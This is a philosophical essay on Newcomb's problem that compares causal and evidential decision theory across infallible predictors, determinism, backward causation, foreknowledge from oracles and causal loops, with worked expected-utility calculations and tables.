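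The dominance argument survives against an Omega that could err but never does. Either act could go with either state of the box, though two of the four combinations never occur. An agent who takes one box and gets her million can truly say that she passed up another $1,000, just as someone who declined to bet on a six can truly say, after the die lands on six, that she would have won.

If Omega is infallible, the argument is in more trouble, and how much depends on why error is impossible. Dominance compares two acts within a single state of the world, so the state must be able to occur with both. Suppose that "two-box and find the million" were impossible in the strictest sense, as a round square is. No world, however remote, would then contain it. The closest world in which she two-boxes would have an empty box, and the closest world in which she one-boxes would have a full one. CDT's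 formula would give

U(one-box) = 1 · 1,000,000 + 0 · 0 = 1,000,000

U(two-box) = 0 · 1,001,000 + 1 · 1,000 = 1,000

and this would favor one-boxing with no arrow from act to prediction. But it is hard to see what could tie the movement of someone's hand, by strict necessity, to a sum of money that someone else put in a box the day before. The calculating Omega is infallible in a weaker sense. Given its measurements, it could be wrong only if a law of nature failed.

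Fourny (2019) argues in *Contingent free choice* that one-boxers and two-boxers have different conceptions of free choice, and so disagree about whether the prediction would have been different had the agent chosen differently. If choice is "independent", the past is the same whatever the agent chooses, so she could always falsify a prediction. If it is "contingent", she could have acted otherwise, but the prediction is correct in every possible world. He considers one-boxing and two-boxing equally rational, each under its own assumption.

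This is too generous to two-boxers who face a perfect Omega. Fourny's definition of independent free choice also requires the choice to be statistically uncorrelated with everything it cannot causally influence. The choice in our example fails this requirement, because the probability that the box is full is 0.5 before we learn the choice and 1 or 0 afterward. The two-boxer can still hold that the prediction would have been the same if she had chosen differently, but she cannot support this by appealing to independence in Fourny's full sense.

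### Is there a jump at 100 percent?

Causalists can also defend two-boxing against a perfect Omega without settling what is possible. According to CDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing at every accuracy below 1. If the agent should take both boxes when Omega errs once in a hundred games, or even once in a million, it would be strange for her to have to leave the $1,000 behind when the chance of error is zero.

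| Accuracy p | Advantage of two-boxing under CDT | Advantage of one-boxing under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $1,000 | $979,000 |
| 0.999999 | $1,000 | $998,998 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $999,000 |

Neither column jumps when accuracy reaches 1. Someone who two-boxes at 0.999999 and one-boxes at 1 follows neither theory, and her position is awkward. An Omega that is certain to be right could be attached to a switch that has one chance in a million of reversing its prediction. She thinks one-boxing is better by $999,000 if the switch stays off. If the switch reverses the prediction, one-boxing is worse by $1,001,000. The probability-weighted average favors one-boxing by $998,998, so she should also one-box with the switch attached, when the prediction's accuracy is 0.999999.

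*Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to think it matters whether the predictor is infallible, meaning certain to be correct, and attributes the thought to a well-documented cognitive illusion. That is plausible, since people tend to give extra weight to the last step from near certainty to certainty. But the argument from continuity does not settle whether to take one box or both. A causalist starts from cases where the probability of a correct prediction is just below 1 and concludes that the agent should also two-box at 1. A one-boxer can start from 1, where the choice seems to be between a million and a thousand, and conclude that the agent should also one-box just below it.

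Teddy Seidenfeld (1984) and Isaac Levi have defended the view that certainty differs in kind from high accuracy. The case for it is that at any accuracy below 1, all four cells of the payoff table have some probability. If a million two-boxers face an Omega that errs once in a million games, we expect one of them to win $1,001,000. At an accuracy of 1, two cells drop out of the table, so no two-boxer wins that amount, and we can no longer make the state-by-state comparison on which dominance depends. A preference that holds at every accuracy below 1 need not hold at 1, just as 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on are all positive but their limit is 0.

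This view fits poorly with how CDT arrives at its $1,000. The weight on "two-box and find the million" is q, whatever Omega's error rate. With q at 0.5 and p at 0.99, the average for two-boxing gives half its weight to an outcome that one two-boxer in a hundred gets. If that weight is a mistake when p is 1, it was already a mistake at 0.99. If it was right at 0.99 because it reflects what the agent can influence, not how often Omega errs, it is still right at 1. So a drop in probability from nearly 0 to 0 is not enough to defeat dominance. It might be enough for the outcome to be impossible, and if Omega predicts by calculation, any impossibility comes from the laws of nature.

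### When the past and the laws fix the choice

If determinism is true, the complete state of the world at an earlier time and the laws of nature together allow only one future. *Decision-making under determinism* explains why this is awkward for a causalist, who wants to evaluate an act by holding fixed whatever the agent cannot causally influence. The agent cannot influence the distant past or the laws, yet together they entail what she will do, so we cannot hold both fixed and vary her act. If she is going to one-box, any world in which she two-boxes has either a different past or a violation of the actual laws.

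Lewis chose the option in which a law is broken. As Ahmed explains Lewis's account, the closest worlds in which someone does what she actually doesn't do match the actual world until shortly before the act. Then a "small miracle" occurs, an inconspicuous violation of the actual laws, and afterward events follow those laws again. In Ahmed's example, Richard Nixon does not press the button on his washing machine. In the closest worlds where he does, perhaps one extra neuron fires, he presses the button, and his clothes are ready an hour later.

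This gives two-boxers what they need. Omega examined the agent last night, and the miracle happens just before she reaches for the boxes, too late for Omega to detect it, so the prediction and the contents of the box stay the same. This also makes Carl's answer easier to understand. In his hypothetical world, the predictor calculated correctly, but a law of nature failed afterward.

In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Dorr (2016) rejects the miracles. He considers someone in a deterministic world who did not blink at a certain moment, and shows that three tempting claims about what would have been true if she had blinked together imply that she would not have blinked. The claims are that the distant past would have been the same (Past), that the laws of nature would still have been true (Laws), and that whatever follows necessarily from things that would have been true would also have been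 true (Closure). Under determinism, the distant past and the laws entail every actual truth, including that she did not blink. The three claims therefore imply that every actual truth would still have been true if she had blinked, a conclusion Dorr calls Triviality.

We could respond to the argument about blinking in four ways. We could accept Triviality, but we can easily work out which dominoes would fall in a different arrangement, and we do this equally well whether or not the dominoes obey deterministic laws. We could deny Closure, but the usual reasons for doubting it involve either impossible suppositions, such as that Dorr is a poached egg, or infinitely many premises, and the argument needs neither. Lewis denies Laws. Dorr denies Past and holds that if the agent had blinked, the earlier history of the world would have been different too.

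The choice between Lewis and Dorr has little practical importance for blinking but a great deal for Omega. Suppose Dorr is right about ordinary counterfactuals and we put them straight into CDT's formula. If the agent had acted otherwise and no law had failed, things would have been different last night. An Omega that measured everything relevant with working equipment would have found the difference and changed its prediction. One-boxing would then come out $999,000 ahead. Ahmed, citing Lewis, holds that a theory whose conditionals let the past vary with the act would not deserve the name "causal". A causalist therefore cannot adopt whichever account of ordinary counterfactuals proves correct. She needs conditionals that keep the past fixed, and Lewis's account provides them only by letting a law fail.

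### Betting on the past

McNamara says in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that it is easy to turn this feature of the standard theory into counterexamples to CDT. Ahmed gives one called "Betting on the Past" in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In the version in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie believes in determinism and must take one of two bets on a proposition P. P is true if the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now takes Bet 2.

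| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Suzie wins $10 | Suzie loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Suzie wins $1 | Suzie loses $10 |

She cannot influence what happened millions of years ago. If r is her credence in P, CDT gives

U(Bet 1) = 10r − (1 − r) = 11r − 1

U(Bet 2) = r − 10(1 − r) = 11r − 10

Bet 1 is better than Bet 2 by $9 whatever r is, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she is certain to lose $1. If she takes Bet 2, the past did determine that she would, so P is true and she is certain to win $1.

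On Lewis's account, Bet 1 wins $10 only in a world where the past determined Suzie to take Bet 2 and a small miracle makes her take Bet 1. Ahmed concludes that taking Bet 1 amounts to betting $1, at ten to one, that the laws of nature will be violated in the next few minutes. Suzie is certain that this will not happen.

*Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* describes a version that is easier to compare with Newcomb's problem. The agent strongly prefers that the distant past determined her to lower her hand, but she also likes raising it. If we value the first at $1,000,000 and the second at $1,000, the payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem with a predictor whose accuracy is 1, except that the distant past replaces Omega.

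People nevertheless react to the two cases differently. Ahmed reports that everyone he tried Suzie's case on, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, including the causalists. He cites Lewis and Sobel as examples of the many reflective people who favor two-boxing even when the predictor is certain to be right. The sample is informal, but the difference needs explaining. Ahmed suggests that a perfect predictor is easy to dismiss as science fiction, whereas plenty of sensible people believe in determinism.

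Causalists in Ahmed's audiences insisted that CDT does not recommend Bet 1. One defense is that Suzie is sure of determinism, so winning or losing $10 is not open to her, and she is choosing only between losing $1 and winning $1. Ahmed replies that CDT cannot drop the $10 outcomes, because Suzie's credence that P would be true is the same whichever bet she took, and it is above zero while she is undecided. The defense also threatens two-boxing. If certainty allows Suzie to rule out outcomes, it also allows an agent who faces a perfect Omega to rule out "two-box and find the million", and CDT then favors taking one box.

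The difficulty does not depend on strict determinism either. Ahmed adds a variant in which the laws are only probabilistic. Bet 1 wins $3 if some proposition Q about the distant past is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. The laws make Q 20 percent likely if the agent takes Bet 1 and 80 percent likely if she takes Bet 2. CDT prefers Bet 1 by $2, although Bet 1 loses 20 cents on average and Bet 2 wins 20 cents.

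Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren answer Ahmed in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2023) by blaming the standard account of counterfactuals, on which the laws would have been different if you had acted differently. In a case from Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, an agent must endorse or deny a deterministic theory that her evidence favors. Suppose she gives the theory a credence of 0.9, is sure that she will endorse it, and gets $1 for a correct answer. Endorsing is worth 90 cents. But on the standard account, if the theory is true and she were to deny it, a miracle would have to occur, so the theory would be false and her denial correct. If the theory is false anyway, her denial is also correct. Denying is therefore worth $1, and CDT advises her to deny a theory she thinks is very probably true.

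Williamson and Sandgren offer two repairs. One is to let counterfactuals range over impossible worlds as well as possible ones, so that we can suppose she acts differently while the laws still hold. The other is to describe the decision in terms that refer to the same things in every world we consider. If the laws stay fixed, denying the theory is worth only 10 cents, and CDT recommends the sensible choice.

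This is a good reply when the bet is on the laws, but it does not by itself help Suzie. If the laws stay fixed along with the past, so does P, and Bet 1 is still $9 better. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) also outlines a semantics on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions of the universe would have been different if you had chosen differently. Conditionals of this kind would also leave P fixed in the formula above. A causalist who accepts them could say that Suzie should take Bet 1 for the same reason she should take both boxes from Omega, and that our reluctance to agree is a mistake about her case.

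A more radical reply is that Suzie's choice does influence the distant past. Ahmed considers the agency theory of causation, which Peter Menzies and Huw Price have defended. On this theory, one event causally depends on another whenever the two would remain correlated even if a free agent directly controlled the second. By this standard, Suzie's bet is a cause of the state of the world in 10 million BC. P would be false if she took Bet 1 and true if she took Bet 2, so CDT values the bets at −$1 and +$1 and recommends Bet 2. For the same reason, it would recommend one-boxing against a perfect Omega. Ahmed thinks that a theory on which everything we do affects the distant past is no longer a theory of causation, though he concedes that it is dogmatic to say exactly where that line falls.

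## Can the simulation still run if the later choice really causes the earlier prediction?

Suppose that Omega predicts with a tachyon receiver. The agent chooses on Wednesday, the receiver picks up a signal from her choice on Monday, and Omega prepares the opaque box on Tuesday. She cannot see into the box or find out what Omega predicted. If S is her state on Sunday and the other letters mean what they did before, the program in order of time is

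```
1  S := her state on Sunday ("one" or "two")
2  Y := A
3  B := $1,000,000 if Y = "one", $0 if Y = "two"
4  A := S
5  W := B if A = "one", B + $1,000 if A = "two"
```

The arrows run S → A → Y → B → W, with another arrow directly from A to W because taking the transparent box adds $1,000. The arrow from A to Y points backward in time, but the model has no causal loop because every path ends at her winnings, W.

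### Clock order and causal order

A computer that runs these lines in chronological order stops at line 2 because A has no value yet. Overwriting line 4 with A := "one" doesn't help because the computer still reaches line 2 first.

A programmer could avoid the error by giving A a provisional value at the start, say "two". Line 2 would then copy the provisional value, the box would be empty whatever A became later, and the program would return $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. If the provisional value were "one", it would return $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Two-boxing returns $1,000 more in both cases, but only because the program omits the arrow from the act to the prediction.

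The program runs properly in causal order, computing each variable after its causes, regardless of when those causes occur. We can find such an order by repeatedly picking a variable whose causes all have values already, which always works in a model without a loop. Here the order is S, A, Y, B, W, and the two interventions on A turn out as follows.

| Variable, in causal order | Day | do(one-box) | do(two-box) |
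|---|---|---|---|
| State S | Sunday | either | either |
| Act A (replaced) | Wednesday | one | two |
| Prediction Y | Monday | one | two |
| Opaque box B | Tuesday | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Winnings W | Wednesday | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The box would be full if she were to one-box and empty if she were to two-box. CDT therefore values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000, so it recommends one-boxing. EDT assigns the same values.

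The receiver doesn't have to be perfect for this. Suppose it garbles one signal in ten, at random. Then

U(one-box) = 0.9 · 1,000,000 + 0.1 · 0 = 900,000

U(two-box) = 0.1 · 1,001,000 + 0.9 · 1,000 = 101,000

Under CDT, one-boxing is better by $799,000 against this unreliable receiver, but two-boxing is better by $1,000 against a brain scanner that never errs. The recommendations differ because the act causally affects the prediction only in the receiver case.

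### Why the date of the prediction does not matter

CDT's formula refers to causal dependence, not to when events happen. To apply it, we need to know which events an act can causally influence. Cavalcanti points out in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) that in Newcomb problems the events it can't influence are typically in the past, but an event can also be out of reach for other reasons. Relativity would exclude any event that only a faster-than-light signal from the act could reach. Relativity does not rule out a decision to smoke changing the smoker's genes, but we exclude that because of what we know about genetics.

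Lewis noted that the predictor could just as well forecast a choice the agent has already made. In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) therefore call the usual order of events a "narrative accident". Putting the prediction first lets the storyteller efficiently rule out the kinds of influence readers are likely to think of, but it does not rule out backward causation.

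So keeping the past as it was and running the world forward from the decision is a shortcut that gives the right answer when nothing before the decision causally depends on it. Lewis's reservation about time travel applies to the tachyon receiver, and a causalist who held Monday's prediction fixed would be misapplying her theory.

### When the agent has the information

In this model, Omega gets news from the future but the agent does not. Lewis was more worried about agents who get such news themselves. In 1981, he called their decisions "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". In a letter to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz the following year, he described someone about to go into battle who could spend all he has on armor. The armor would greatly improve his chances of surviving, but he has excellent reason to trust news from the future that he will survive.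 The news does not include whether he will have bought the armor. Lewis had "no idea" whether buying it would be rational, and suggested that the distinction between rational and irrational conduct might break down in this case.

The difficulty is partly about chance. Lewis held that our credence in an outcome should normally match the objective chance we think it has, a rule he called the Principal Principle. He made an exception for information he called inadmissible, such as a reliable crystal ball's report of how a coin will land. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011, published in the *Philosophical Review* in 2012) argues that this exception conflicts with Lewis's two-boxing.

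One of Price's cases, "Chewcomb", involves a bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays £100, and a correct bet on tails pays £50. Satan, who can see the future, tells the agent that the coin lands tails about 99 percent of the times she bets. In "Boxy Chewcomb", an opaque box will contain £1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight and nothing if it lands heads. The agent can take the opaque box alone or also take a visible £1,000. Satan reports that the coin lands tails in 99 percent of the cases where people take only the opaque box, and heads in 99 percent of the cases where they also take the £1,000.

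| Option | Value using the coin's 50 percent chance | Value using Satan's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Chewcomb: bet on heads | £50 | £1 |
| Chewcomb: bet on tails | £25 | £49.50 |
| Boxy Chewcomb: take one box | £500,000 | £990,000 |
| Boxy Chewcomb: take both boxes | £501,000 | £11,000 |

Price thinks the agent should use Satan's figures in both cases, and so bet on tails and take one box. Anyone who lets a crystal ball override the chances seems committed to this. But the agent's choice of boxes does not influence the coin, at least on an objective view of causation, so CDT recommends taking both boxes.

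Price responds by proposing a different account of causation, on which an outcome causally depends on an act if and only if an expert evidential decision maker, when judging how good the act would be, would take it to change the outcome's probability. Taking one box then makes tails more likely in the causal sense too, so CDT agrees with EDT. This account makes causation partly subjective and resembles Lewis's explanation of chance through its role in guiding credence. Price expects both sides to suspect a verbal trick, but maintains that an account of causation should explain why causal facts matter to people deciding what to do.

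I think his two cases support different conclusions. In Chewcomb, Satan's 99 percent applies whichever side the agent bets on, so she can be 99 percent confident of tails, treat the coin as unaffected by her bet, and conclude that tails is the better bet. This is ordinary causal reasoning with an unusual source of evidence. In Boxy Chewcomb, Satan's information connects the result with her choice of boxes. She can let that information determine her credence in tails and still take both boxes, because under CDT the expected value of doing so is £1,000 higher whatever her credence is. So a causalist can accept Lewis's exception about crystal balls without becoming a one-boxer, and Boxy Chewcomb is just as hard for her as the original Newcomb problem.

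Price imagines someone who bets on tails but takes both boxes, then asks the one-boxer why she left £1,000 behind. Price replies that, on his account of causation, she would not have had the million if she had taken both. As Bourne and Caddick Bourne observe, two-boxers have always been able to say something similar, since they deny that they would have been rich if they had taken one box. Price's reply will therefore satisfy only those who already accept his account of causal dependence.

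### Gallow's oracle

In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that information from the future creates no new problem for CDT. By "foreknowledge" he means knowledge that is caused by the future event it is about. Most knowledge of the future is not like this. Gallow knows that it will snow in Toronto next winter, but next winter's snow did not cause him to believe it.

Gallow calls any source of foreknowledge "the oracle", whether it is a time traveler, a crystal ball or a woman whose eyes detect tachyons. The oracle's prophecies are generally about future events, caused by those events, and accurate. Gallow assumes that the future is as fixed as the past. Oracles needn't be possible for his purposes, as long as an agent could reasonably take seriously the possibility that she has met one.

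He formulates CDT with a function called "would". Give it an act A and a possible world w, and it returns a probability for each world that A would tend to bring about if w were actual. With C(w) for the agent's credence in w, and D(A, w) for the average desirability of the worlds that A would bring about from w, weighted by those probabilities,

U(A) = Σ C(w) · D(A, w)

For the tachyon-receiving Omega, one-boxing would lead from every world to one with a full box, and two-boxing to one with an empty box. The function can therefore represent backward causation without treating time specially.

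Gallow first applies it to an ordinary prediction. In "No Difference", an agent must choose between two boxes, Lefty and Righty. Both contain $100 if someone predicted yesterday that she would take Lefty, and $10 if they predicted Righty. She is certain that the prediction is accurate. Let c be her credence that she will take Lefty.

| World | Credence | What Lefty would get her | What Righty would get her |
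|---|---|---|---|
| $100 in each, she takes Lefty | c | $100 | $100 |
| $100 in each, she takes Righty | 0 | $100 | $100 |
| $10 in each, she takes Lefty | 0 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 in each, she takes Righty | 1 − c | $10 | $10 |

Both acts have a utility of 100c + 10(1 − c), so CDT is indifferent between them. EDT values Lefty at $100 and Righty at $10. Gallow admits that taking Lefty is intuitive, but thinks the intuition confuses control over what to believe with control over what is in the boxes. A follower of EDT would pay up to $90 for the right to take Lefty. A friend who could see into both boxes would think this a waste of money, whichever amount she saw.

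Gallow's first lesson for causalists is to distrust their intuitions when they control their evidence about something but not the thing itself, and to ask how the options would look to a better-informed observer. A committed one-boxer will not accept this, for the same reason she isn't persuaded by the friend who has seen inside Omega's box. He aims to show that someone who already accepts CDT's verdict on No Difference has no further reason to worry about oracles.

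### A sticker from the future

"Sticker" replaces the predictor with an oracle. Santa has left one gift for the agent and one for her sister, and one contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent has a decorative sticker to put on one of the gifts, and the oracle tells her that the gift with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy. Should she put the sticker on her own gift?

Suppose she values the toy at 1 and the coal at 0, and that before hearing the oracle she thought all four combinations of toy and sticker were equally likely. The answer depends on whether we account for the prophecy before or after imagining the act.

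Under CDT, we first take account of the prophecy, which leaves two worlds, each with a probability of ½. In one, she has the toy and will put the sticker on her own gift. In the other, her sister has the toy and she will put the sticker on her sister's gift. We then suppose that she puts the sticker on her own gift, leaving the contents of both gifts as they are. She has the toy in one of the two worlds, so the act is worth ½. Putting the sticker on her sister's gift is also worth ½.

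Christopher Hitchcock proposed the opposite order in 2016. We first suppose that she puts the sticker on her own gift, which leaves the toy equally likely to be in either gift. We then apply the prophecy, which rules out the world where her gift contains coal. Putting the sticker on her own gift is now worth 1, and putting it on her sister's 0.

Gallow proves that, in models of this kind, the order makes no difference when the agent's evidence concerns only variables that her act does not influence. The order can matter when she has evidence about the effects of her act, which an oracle provides. He sides with CDT's order because the sticker does not change what Santa put in the gifts. Price and the philosopher John Roberts think it does, in the sense that her choice causes the earlier gift. Gallow assumes they are wrong, so Sticker will not persuade anyone who shares their view of causation.

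### Chances, armor and unwelcome prophecies

Some cases require a change in how causalists use chances. A bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays out $150 if the coin lands heads, for a net gain of $100 or a loss of $50. The oracle says that the coin will land tails. If we calculate what would happen by using the coin's 50 percent chance, betting is worth

½ · 100 − ½ · 50 = $25

in every world, and CDT recommends a bet that the agent knows she will lose.

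Gallow blames the assumption that the probability of a result if an agent were to bet is always its objective chance given that she bets. Suppose someone declines a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. We say she would have won, even though the chance of heads was 50 percent. He also holds that anything causally independent of a choice stays as it actually is when we imagine choosing differently. The coin therefore lands tails in every world the agent takes seriously, so betting is worth −$50 and under CDT she should not bet.

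The lesson does not settle the armor case, because her survival does depend on her choice. In Gallow's version, she has a 90 percent chance of surviving with armor and a 10 percent chance without it. Keeping her savings is worth 1 to her and surviving is worth 10, so she values surviving with her savings at 11. The oracle says that she will survive. Gallow also requires Strong Centering, which means that if she chooses an act, what would happen if she chose it is what actually happens.

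Let b be her credence that she will buy the armor. If she is going to buy it, she will survive without her savings, for a value of 10, and going without it would have been worth 0.1 · 11 + 0.9 · 1 = 2. If she is not going to buy it, she will survive with her savings, for a value of 11, and buying it would have been worth 0.9 · 10 = 9. So

U(buy) = 10b + 9(1 − b) = 9 + b

U(not buy) = 2b + 11(1 − b) = 11 − 9b

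CDT recommends buying the armor if b is above 0.2 and not buying it if b is below 0.2. The oracle said only that she will survive, not that she would survive whatever she did. If she buys the armor, it may well be the reason she survives.

Gallow's third lesson is that an agent who has no control over her evidence about an outcome may therefore feel, wrongly, that she has no control over the outcome. He agrees that CDT is defective because its advice depends on what the agent expects to do, but the same defect appears with ordinary predictions. If a fairy godmother has left a cake in whichever city she predicted the agent would visit, CDT recommends the city the agent thinks she is more likely to choose. In Death in Damascus, CDT recommends the city she thinks she is less likely to choose, and Gallow constructs a matching case with an oracle and two biased coins.

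Gallow's fourth lesson concerns prophecies about the choice itself. An agent can have $1 or $100, and the oracle says that she will take the $1. She should still take the $100, because knowing that we will do something foolish does not make it sensible. If she takes the $100, she will not have known that she would take the $1, because it will not have been true. Gallow compares taking the $1 because of the prophecy to the reasoning of someone who knows that he will sleep through an important meeting and concludes that he has no reason to get up.

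Reuben Stern proposed in 2021 that we hold foreknowledge fixed when evaluating acts. In his example, smoking causes lung cancer by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells the agent that her lungs will blacken. Stern thinks she may as well smoke. Gallow adds to the example that the agent is confident that only smoking blackens lungs. Not smoking would then be evidence that the prophecy was mistaken or that she misremembered it, so she should not take the prophecy for granted while deciding. A prophecy that influences the choice it describes raises further difficulties, which we discuss in the next section.

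Gallow concludes that every supposed problem is either no problem for a causalist, a fault in how we calculate what would happen, or an old difficulty that also arises without foreknowledge. His argument is convincing for the cases he considers, but it defends only his own version of CDT. Lewis rejected Strong Centering and in effect used objective chances to work out what an act would bring about. Gallow says he is not claiming that Lewis's version escapes new problems, so Lewis may have been right to worry about his own theory.

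### Effingham's thumbs

Nikk Effingham argues in *Time Travel* (2020) that when time travel is involved, causalists should often choose as evidentialists do, but for causal reasons. In one of his cases, which he takes from Daniel Nolan, you have traveled back in time to an archaeological dig where people keep whatever they find, and you want a certain statue. The aged remains of tomorrow's newspaper, brought back from the future, report that a person with one thumb will find it. The report is probably true. Because everyone else appears to have both thumbs and you value the statue more than one of yours, Effingham thinks you should cut off a thumb with the hedge clippers you have.

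Effingham imagines a healthy man who plans to travel to 1930 and kill his grandfather. A bookmaker offers odds of ten million to one on the man succeeding. It would be foolish to take the bet, since we know something will stop him. Effingham infers that when we work out what an act would lead to, we should treat any possible world, however improbable, as closer to the actual world than an impossible one.

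Effingham applies this to an enemy whom you can trick into trying to use a time machine. Tricking him would lose you 20 units of value, and his death would gain you 1,000. You are certain that, once tricked, he would activate the machine unless one very improbable event caused a virus to kill him first. Effingham argues that almost all journeys into the past are impossible and the rest extremely improbable, so if you tricked the enemy, the virus would kill him. The trick is then worth 1,000 − 20 = 980. The trick has no physical connection with the virus, but Effingham thinks that the counterfactual connection between them either is causation or can replace it in CDT.

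Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that this argument is at best about impossibility, not time travel, and that it does not extend to the thumb case. If we hold fixed that a person with one thumb finds the statue, you cannot find it with both thumbs. But cutting off your thumb causes the discovery only if worlds where you cut it off and find the statue are closer than worlds where you cut it off and some other one-thumbed person finds it. We have no reason to think they are, since losing a thumb doesn't help you dig and probably slows you down.

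We could exclude the other finder by also holding fixed that everyone else has two thumbs. Together, these two facts entail that you find the statue, just as if the newspaper had named you. You would then have no reason to use the clippers to help you find it. You could keep digging, pleased about the statue but sorry that you will somehow lose a thumb. I think this reply succeeds. The newspaper makes cutting off your thumb good evidence that you will find the statue, but Effingham has not shown that cutting it off would help you find the statue.

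Bourne and Caddick Bourne conclude more broadly that one-boxers and two-boxers have incompatible standards of rationality, and that each can make the other look absurd without proving her irrational. They extend this even to a predictor that receives an accurate record, from the future, of how many boxes the agent actually takes. She might decide to take both boxes but, because of a last-moment accident, grasp only the opaque one. The record would then show that she took one box, and the opaque box would contain £1,000,000. They say that a causalist can therefore defend trying to take both. If the million is there, she will get it, and at least she will not have deliberately given up the £1,000. They concede that CDT does not require her to reason this way, because she could instead focus on the fact that successfully taking both boxes causes the opaque one to be empty.

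The numbers do not leave her free to choose between these two lines of thought. Let f be the probability that an attempt to take both boxes ends with her taking only the opaque one. If an attempt to take one box always succeeds, it is worth £1,000,000, while an attempt to take both is worth

1,000,000f + 1,000(1 − f)

If the chance of an accident, f, is 0.01, trying to take both boxes has an expected payoff of £10,990. This is worse than trying to take one box unless an accident is certain. A causalist who defends trying to take both treats the presence or absence of the million as fixed whatever she does, but CDT allows this only when her act does not causally affect what is in the box.

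## When is there a true loop, with no consistent outcome or several?

If Omega had a tachyon receiver and the agent could see into the box it had prepared, there would be a causal loop. Her choice would cause the prediction, the prediction would determine the contents of the box, and what she saw would affect her choice.

### A transparent box

In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The agent sees whether Omega's box holds the million, and then takes that box alone or both. Suppose that Omega uses the tachyon receiver, so its prediction matches what she actually does. Her choice depends on her policy, a rule that gives an act for each thing she might observe. In order of time, the program is

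```
1  Y := A
2  B := $1,000,000 if Y = "one", $0 if Y = "two"
3  A := the act her policy gives for B
4  W := B if A = "one", B + $1,000 if A = "two"
```

If her policy depends on the box, no order of computation works, because line 1 needs A, line 2 needs Y from line 1, and line 3 needs B. We can still read the lines as equations and look for consistent histories, which are assignments of values that satisfy every line at once. The only two candidates are a full box with one-boxing and an empty box with two-boxing.

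| Policy | Suppose the box is full | Suppose the box is empty | Consistent histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | She one-boxes: consistent | She one-boxes: contradiction | One, paying $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | She two-boxes: contradiction | She two-boxes: consistent | One, paying $1,000 |
| One-box only if full | She one-boxes: consistent | She two-boxes: consistent | Two, paying $1,000,000 and $1,000 |
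| One-box only if empty | She two-boxes: contradiction | She one-boxes: contradiction | None |

An agent who one-boxes only if the box is full might find a million or nothing, and the problem does not determine which. If the agent instead one-boxes only when the box is empty, no outcome is consistent, so such an agent cannot face this problem.

Both problems are familiar from stories about time travel. In *Equivalence of Grandfather and Information Antinomy Under Intervention*, Baumeler and Tselentis (2020) illustrate the first, where no history is consistent, with a robot that travels back in time and dismantles its younger self. The dismantled robot can't make the journey, but if it doesn't make the journey, nothing dismantles it. They call this the grandfather antinomy. In their information antinomy, several histories are consistent. Someone wakes up to find a book by the bed with the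 proof of a longstanding mathematical problem, and later travels back and leaves the book there. Nobody worked out the proof, and the book could just as well have contained a different one.

Baumeler and Tselentis prove that if agents are free to adopt any policy, a set-up that allows either antinomy also allows the other. This is true even though the information antinomy involves no contradiction and so seems milder. The proof is short for a single agent. Suppose doing x would lead her to observe a, and doing y would lead her to observe something else, b.

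- Let her policy be to do y if she observes a, and x otherwise. If she observes a, she does y, so she should have observed b. If she observes anything else, she does x, so she should have observed a. No history is consistent.
- Let her policy be to do x if she observes a, and y otherwise. If she observes a, she does x, which leads to a. If she observes b, she does y, which leads to b. Both histories are consistent.

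A single agent therefore avoids both antinomies under every policy only if she would observe the same thing whatever she did. Omega cannot predict her actual choice correctly, show her the result before she chooses, and also leave her free to adopt any policy. With several agents, what each one observes must not depend on her own act when we hold the others' acts fixed.

The contradiction can arise without free choice. *Accommodating Retrocausality with Free Will* (2015) describes two laboratories that exchange messages while time runs in opposite directions in each. One contains a machine that sends back whatever digit it receives, and the other contains a machine that sends back the opposite digit. If the copying machine receives 0, it sends 0, and the inverting machine then sends 1, which contradicts the 0 that the copying machine received. Starting with 1 also produces a contradiction,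 so the combined system has no valid initial conditions. An agent who one-boxes only if the box is empty corresponds to the inverting machine, and Omega corresponds to the copying machine.

Making the receiver unreliable does not ensure a single consistent history. Suppose it reverses one signal in ten. An agent who one-boxes only if the box is empty then has no consistent history in nine games out of ten. In the tenth, she has two: either the box is full and she two-boxes, or it is empty and she one-boxes. An agent who one-boxes only if the box is full has two consistent histories in nine games out of ten and none in the tenth.

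### What an intervention returns

An intervention on the act removes the loop, because the act no longer depends on the box. To evaluate one-boxing, we replace line 3 with A := "one". A computer can then run the program in the order A, Y, B, W. The prediction is "one", the box is full, and she wins $1,000,000. If we replace line 3 with A := "two" instead, the box is empty and she wins $1,000. Each intervention gives a single answer, even for a policy that has two consistent histories or none.

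That answer can contradict what the agent sees. Suppose she sees that the box is empty and considers one-boxing. Under do(one-box), the box is full and she collects a million.

CDT should take her observation into account. In MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, the causal value of an act is its expected utility given both the intervention and what the agent has observed. In our notation, this is

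E[W | do(A = a), B = b]

If the agent sees an empty box, the formula for the value of do(one-box) divides by the probability that the box is empty under do(one-box), which is zero. The result is 0/0, so one-boxing has no defined value, while two-boxing is worth $1,000. If she sees a full box, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing has no defined value. An agent who always chose the act with a defined value would one-box only if the box was full. That policy has two consistent histories, so her decision procedure would not determine whether she finds the box full or empty.

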